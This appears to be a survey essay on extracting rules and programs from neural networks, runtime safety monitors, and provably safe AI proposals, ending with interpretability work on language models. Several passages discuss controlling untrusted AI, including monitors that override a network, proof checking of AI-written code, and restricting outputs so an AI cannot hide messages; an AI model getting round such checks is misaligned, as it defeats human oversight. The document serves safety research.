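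Darrah, Taylor and Skias extracted rules from dynamic cell structure (DCS) networks in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004). A DCS divides the possible inputs into cells, and each input belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. Learning moves the centres and adds new ones. To turn a cell into a rule, they recorded the lowest and highest value of each input among the training examples in that cell. One rule applies to speeds between Mach 0.739 and 0.774 and altitudes between about 20,300 and 21,200 feet, with similar limits on two angles. It gives a range for each of four coefficients.

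These rules describe boxes, but the cells have slanted sides, so the boxes can overlap or leave gaps. In a test on a standard dataset of 150 irises from three species, the rules and the network agreed on 82% of cases. Darrah and colleagues had not yet settled how to measure the accuracy of the rules for flight data, which came from a simulator. If the rules also disagreed with the network on 18% of states in flight, the bound Tδ would pass 100% by the sixth step.

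A later algorithm produces rules that agree with a trained DCS 100% of the time. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, notes that people cannot easily understand these rules, although a computer can run them like a fixed network. The geometry explains why. An input x is closer to centre u than to centre v if

2(v − u)·x < |v|² − |u|²

An exact description of a cell needs one condition for each neighbouring cell, and each condition compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, as a network unit does. A proof about these exact rules would carry over in full to the network as it was when the rules were extracted, but it could no longer hold once the network learned something new.

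Darrah and colleagues used the readable rules mainly to find places that needed a closer look. They compared the ranges in the rules with those in the project's requirements. A rule that extends outside the permitted range can reveal a mistake, such as starting the network with all values at zero, even though speed and altitude cannot be zero in normal flight. They also proposed checking whether the rules' coefficients change smoothly between neighbouring cells, as the designers intended. After a simulated failure, engineers could use the rules to find where the network had learned from inputs outside the expected range, and run more simulations there.

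Engineers can use extracted rules to look for faults without a proof that carries over, because they can check any suspicious rule on the network itself. But rules that look fine are only weak evidence that the network is fine. In *Rule extraction as a formal method*, Taylor and Darrah (2005) argue that rule extraction should count as one of the mathematical techniques engineers use to verify software. The rules are precise enough for this, and Darrah and colleagues suggested giving them to a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach. If the rules are only approximate, though, the model checker would be verifying the approximation rather than the network.

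### Certify the network or deploy the program

If the program replaces the network, the proof doesn't have to carry over, because it already applies to the system in use. The question is then how much worse the program performs than the network.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) makes the best-known argument against keeping the black box. If an explanation always matched the model, Rudin argues, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and its users can't tell which cases those are.

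Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a defendant's record. One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as well.

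Rudin advises training a readable model from the start, which differs from extracting one from a network. Extraction may still give a better program. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, and the 2018 search for racing programs mostly failed without a network to imitate. The argument against relying on an imperfect explanation also applies to extracted programs, but it isn't an objection to deploying them.

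The main reply is that the programs are clearly worse on some tasks, such as Ringer and Tokic's tree for the running robot and the 2018 racing programs. Images, sound and language are harder still, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using explicit software wherever it does better than machine learning, but expects it to do worse on the tasks machine learning does best. People will keep using networks for those tasks, so someone still has to make them safe.

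How much performance matters depends on the task. If someone can prove that a car will stay on the track, a slower lap matters little. But less accurate medical diagnoses may lead to deaths, even if the program that makes them provably meets its specification.

### The program as a runtime check

Another option is to run both the program and the network. If the system follows the program whenever the two disagree, the network is redundant, because the result is always the program's output. The network can contribute only if the system sometimes uses the network's output instead.

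The proof about the program can determine when it is safe to let the network act. Suppose someone has proved that from any state in a set S, the program keeps the system safe and inside S. At each step, a monitor predicts where the network's chosen action would lead. If the next state is in S, the network's action goes ahead; otherwise, the program takes over. As long as the predictions are right, a system that starts in S never leaves it, whatever the network does.

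For example, suppose a network drives a car and the backup program brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The network outputs a command every tenth of a second, and the car travels 2 metres in that time. If the network's command would keep the car moving at the same speed towards an obstacle, the monitor allows it only if the obstacle is at least 42 metres away. At 41 metres, the backup program brakes instead, and the car stops 1 metre from the obstacle.

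Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a similar design with an advanced controller and a more conservative backup, in which the system only has to look about two steps ahead. The backup could be an extracted program or a simple controller written by hand, since it doesn't have to match the network. It should be safe from as many states as possible, because the monitor then interrupts the network less often.

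This means that the model of the environment, rather than the network, has to be shown correct. If the road is icy and the car slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 67 metres to stop, and the monitor intervenes too late. Ammann therefore suggests also checking whether the observations match the model, and switching to a more cautious policy when they don't. A guarantee that depends on a model is more useful if something checks the model. A commenter on Ammann's reply calls this kind of monitoring an excellent idea, but goes too far in saying that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

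### Extracting code and proving it safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to make replacement the rule for the most powerful AI systems. Their plan has four steps:

1. Train neural networks to discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. Write a specification of what the system must and must not do. People stay in charge of this step, with help from AI.
3. Produce ordinary code that does what the network learned.
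4. Produce a proof that the code meets the specification.

Only the code would run, and secure hardware would first check its proof, blocking any code without one. An untrustworthy AI could write both the code and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one proof checker that is only 300 lines long.

For step 3, a language model could write the code directly, or a second AI could extract it from the network's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance. They argue that networks are powerful because they are much easier to train than ordinary programs, since gradual adjustments work on weights but not on code. Once a network has learned a good algorithm, a conventional program should be able to run it just as well.

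A network is already a program that multiplies and adds numbers, but to be useful, the extracted code must be simple enough for someone to prove things about it. It is an open question whether such code exists for everything that networks can do. Michaud and colleagues' addition program shows that it exists for a very simple task. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that turning a network's knowledge into code may require AI as capable as people. If so, the code could come too late for a plan meant to make such AI safe.

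They call their approach the only path to controllable AI of that kind. They argue in part that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, the property can be violated. This is right in principle, because a proof could go through the states one by one. But such a proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so a system may be safe even if nobody has a proof.

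### Disputes over models and specifications

Extraction provides only part of what a safety proof needs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs to verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. An extracted program can serve as the model of the system. The other two inputs are central to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), which defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One way to build such a system is to use extracted code. Another is to leave the AI unchanged and have the verifier check each output before anyone acts on it.

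Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof can only be about a simplified description of the world. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers had proved that part of the landing software was free of certain design errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate.

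Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being precise, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and finding that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann admits that this test is beyond current abilities, and it would also reject some useful gene therapies. What it guarantees also depends heavily on the specification, since a DNA sequence that codes for a poison could pass.

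The other main difficulty is writing the specification. A rule that nobody may log in to a computer without a password can be stated precisely, and Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with such goals. It is much harder to state precisely that a program must not cause harm. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program whose requests all look normal but happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

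Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for better understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. But Ammann also presents it as a way to contain AI that might be able to manipulate people, and another commenter asks how anyone could write a cautious model of human psychology. Part of Ammann's answer is to limit what the AI can communicate. This works only when a verifier can prove that a problem has a single correct solution, because the AI must then either give that solution or decline, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

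Another objection is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. This is the same transfer problem, with a physical device in place of the network. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware.

Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that if an AI system never makes a false claim, and people assume that it never does, it cannot match humans on every task. For example, a person can easily verify some programs that the system cannot. Omohundro answered an older version of this objection in the discussion of Dickson's post, arguing that no method can verify every program, but engineers can design the programs they need so that they can be verified.

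### Cheaper proofs in 2026

AI has made a large difference to proofs about code since Dickson doubted that it would make enough of a difference in time. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 prediction that automated proof was about to improve dramatically.

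However, these libraries are ordinary software, so the result concerns step 4 of the plan, not step 3, the extraction of code from networks. It also does not answer the hardest part of Dickson's objection, about modelling the world and specifying harm.

The largest public effort in this area has also moved towards ordinary software. Dalrymple led this programme, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had dropped the programme's machine-learning part and was widening the rest from physical control systems to general tools for mathematical assurance, including for software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* attributes the change to AI agents now writing software much faster than anyone can verify it. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where people can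 verify an existing program or circuit design without extracting it from a network.

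## How far does this reach into large language models?

Nobody has turned a whole language model into a readable program. Researchers have written rules and short programs for individual parts of models with up to three billion parameters, and have trained small language models whose workings are easier to read. They have also replaced language models with code on narrow tasks.

### Rules for attention features

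A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers often study features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal vectors that ideally stands for one concept. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, which is slow and subjective.

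In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead looked for explicit rules in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. One feature in its first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier. They call this a skip-gram rule because any number of words can come between the two.

The method extracts such rules from the weights. For each output feature, it picks the 100 input features that would most increase that output feature if the head attended to them. For each of these input features, it picks the 100 features that would draw the most attention to that input feature when present at the current word. It then ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs and keeps the best.

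About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, but they worked less well in later layers. Some features also need other kinds of rule. One feature becomes active at the "com" in a web address unless "twitter" occurs in the text, because "twitter" draws attention away from the "://". Friedman and colleagues found possible exceptions of this kind for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. Someone who reads only the texts that activate a feature can easily miss these exceptions. Other features depend on counts, such as one that tends to be stronger when "games" has occurred several times.

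The test was lenient because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that didn't activate it, so it rarely included near misses. The rules also predict only whether a feature is active, and they don't cover the feedforward layers. The full set of rules is also long. Each head had a dictionary of 2,048 features, so 100 rules per feature would add up to about 29 million rules for the attention heads alone.

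### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write the descriptions. They showed it how a head distributed its attention over sample sentences, and it wrote a Python function to predict this from the text. It revised the function once after they showed it the function's best and worst results. They then chose the best program for each head from all those written for heads in the same model. For 96% of heads in GPT-2 small, the best program was written for a different head.

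The average overlap between the programs' attention and the real attention was 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% in a Llama model with three billion. An appendix gives lower figures for the first two, 61% and 67%. To measure the effect of the mismatch, the researchers replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. They tested this on the same kind of children's stories that the programs were based on.

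Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads with programs also made no significant difference on multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence that the programs capture what the heads do, because deleting heads worked about as well until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were deleted. The perplexity results are more convincing, since programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama. But each program replaces only the calculation of which tokens a head attends to. The network still computes what information the head copies from those tokens, and does everything else.

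### Models with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a language model to be easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000, so each unit connected to only a few others.

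They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every unit outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

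Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 40 symbols they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody had designed to be readable.

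These models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists both limits. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

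A small circuit can also misrepresent its model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models of short stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search had assembled it from parts that the model presumably uses for something else.

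In another test, the right pronoun depended on the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81% of the time when the genders were the same, so it can't have relied on this shortcut alone. Many of the circuits did rely on it alone, and were almost always wrong when the genders matched. Drori mostly set the removed units to zero, and suspects that fixing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful but larger circuits.

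Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a Python condition describing those places. The condition passed if restoring the weight only where the condition was true undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the condition was false undid at most 25%. The condition also had to pass reliably on new text.

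| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable condition |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description. A condition also shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes.

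Others limit how many units can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 feedforward units in each layer active at each word. They looked for small groups of units that reproduced a single prediction, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer units were enough to keep the predicted word at 95% or more of its original probability, and the median was 12 units. Each group explains one prediction and leaves the attention heads unchanged.

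Two methods simplify existing models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training left GPT-2 using only 0.22% of its attention connections, while its prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix. They replaced all the attention and feedforward matrices at once only in GPT-2 small, which then needed more training. Both methods reduce the number of connections someone has to study, but neither produces a program.

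### Code that replaces a language model on one task

Ordinary code may be able to replace a language model that does the same narrow job many times, such as grading other language models' answers. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes grading programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. A single program was right 62% of the time on average across five datasets. Combining 20 programs raised this to 71%, and combining 50 raised it hardly any further. When the older GPT-4o wrote the programs, accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on one dataset and 8.3 on another.

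*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studies programs that rate how relevant a document is to a search topic. The programs matched language models' level of agreement only when each topic had its own program, because most of the agreement came from topic-specific rules and term lists. Writing a program becomes worthwhile after about 200 to 350 documents per topic. Each program captures a language model's judgement on a single topic, not its general ability to judge relevance.

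A program can also pass difficult cases back to the language model. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), a language model writes a Python function to replace one step of a longer task. The function can return no answer, in which case the system calls the original model. If the function returns a wrong answer, nothing corrects it, so the method keeps only functions that rarely return wrong answers on held-out examples.

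In all these cases the code copies the language model's answers, as in black-box extraction, so it doesn't show how the model reaches them. Zheng and colleagues' control programs, described earlier, don't show this either.

### How long would a whole program be?

The main reason to doubt that a short program could reproduce a language model is that the model stores so many facts. No general rule gives a person's date of birth, so a program that gives the same answers as the model must store the date.

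Researchers have estimated how much a network can store by training it on random data, which it can only memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels.

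These figures give a rough minimum length for a faithful program, assuming that the model stores as many bits per parameter as the networks in the experiments, that none of what it stores can be derived from shorter rules, and that the program must reproduce all of it. This minimum in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

| Parameters | At 0.8 bits each | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
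|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2 small) | 12 MB | 31 MB | 56 MB |
| 3 billion | 300 MB | 750 MB | 1.35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 100 GB | 250 GB | 450 GB |

At 40 bytes per line, the program for the three-billion-parameter model would have between 7.5 and 34 million lines. Readable code would be several times longer, because it holds much less information per byte than compressed data does. The model's weights usually take 16 bits each, so even the shortest faithful program would be only 4 to 20 times smaller than the weight file.

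The second assumption is the most doubtful. Morris and colleagues found that once a model has more training data than it can memorise, it memorises less about individual examples and starts to generalise. Much of what a real model stores may therefore follow from shorter rules, which would make these estimates too high. But there are still very many facts. According to a study cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters.

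A program can be long without being hard to understand or prove things about. If most of it were a table of facts, with a short procedure for looking them up, one could study the procedure without reading the table. It is unclear whether the knowledge in a language model can be separated this way. Gao and colleagues also mention a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, regardless of the facts they store.

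### Short programs inside a large model

A short program may describe parts of a language model's behaviour even if none describes the whole model. The best-known example is the induction head, the lookup in Huang and colleagues' seven-line copying program. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for copying repeated sequences, described in the section on faithfulness, suggest that language models also have a common mechanism for this copying. Huang and colleagues consider it plausible that language models contain separate subprograms for different tasks, but they have not tested this.

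Such subprograms may be hard to separate from the rest of the model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) looked for circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type. The first bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The second was right on 255 of another 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts in its test, but it included all of the model's 144 attention heads. The quotation-mark circuit from the same round had only 17 connections and failed on one prompt.

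The model also had a backup for quotation marks. When Somani removed the two attention heads the circuit relied on, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. A short program may therefore describe only one of the ways a model performs a task.

### What AI-written programs and proofs change

AI has already made it much cheaper to write descriptions of network parts. Hayes and colleagues paid about $150 for 1,664 programs, one for each attention head in four models, or about nine cents per program. By comparison, each of Gao and colleagues' circuits took a researcher about a day. AI systems can also write machine-checked proofs, such as Claude's proofs about software libraries, described in the previous section, and programs with millions of lines of code, though that is still too much for a person to read.

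A cheap program is not necessarily faithful to the LLM judge it replaces. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, correcting programs based on their known errors did not improve agreement on new passages, and averaging more than three programs per topic added very little. Using a better model to write the programs did help, as the results with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 show.

In one of Somani's experiments, a short program for tracking quotation marks matched a neural circuit on every example used to select the program. A logic solver then found a counterexample. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the program gave a double mark and the circuit a single one. The solver worked on a small network that imitated the circuit on a limited set of inputs, because encoding the attention heads of a GPT-2-sized model directly was intractable. Attention heads multiply variable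 quantities together, which makes them hard to encode.

To get a proof at that size, Somani changed the model. The main steps were to:

1. Train a model with piecewise-linear versions of some operations, then remove layer normalisation.
2. Replace the attention patterns of the two heads with programs in a small, restricted language.
3. Retrain only the parts that carry the programs' results into the rest of the model, with everything else fixed.
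4. Extract a circuit again, which left one feedforward layer and one of the two program heads.

The resulting circuit provably chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, even after any sufficiently small change to its final internal vector. Steps 2 and 3 raised perplexity from 24.7 to 25.6. The proof took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent searching, so a better automatic prover would have made little difference. Most of the difficulty was in building a checkable circuit. The proof applies only to the rebuilt circuit, and Somani does not claim that the original heads work like the programs.

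Somani still supplied the specification by choosing the prompts, the two possible answers and the programming language. The solver found an input outside the chosen set that makes the circuit fail. The right quotation mark is easy to specify, but Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe AI would need specifications of harm, which faster proof-writing doesn't supply.

AI could also try to write the missing proof that a program agrees with its network. Such a proof has to account for all the network's weights, including those that no program explains, and the worst-case errors from unexplained parts compound from layer to layer. Hayes and colleagues' programs would leave much to account for, since many heads matched their best program by less than 60% and the feedforward layers had no programs.
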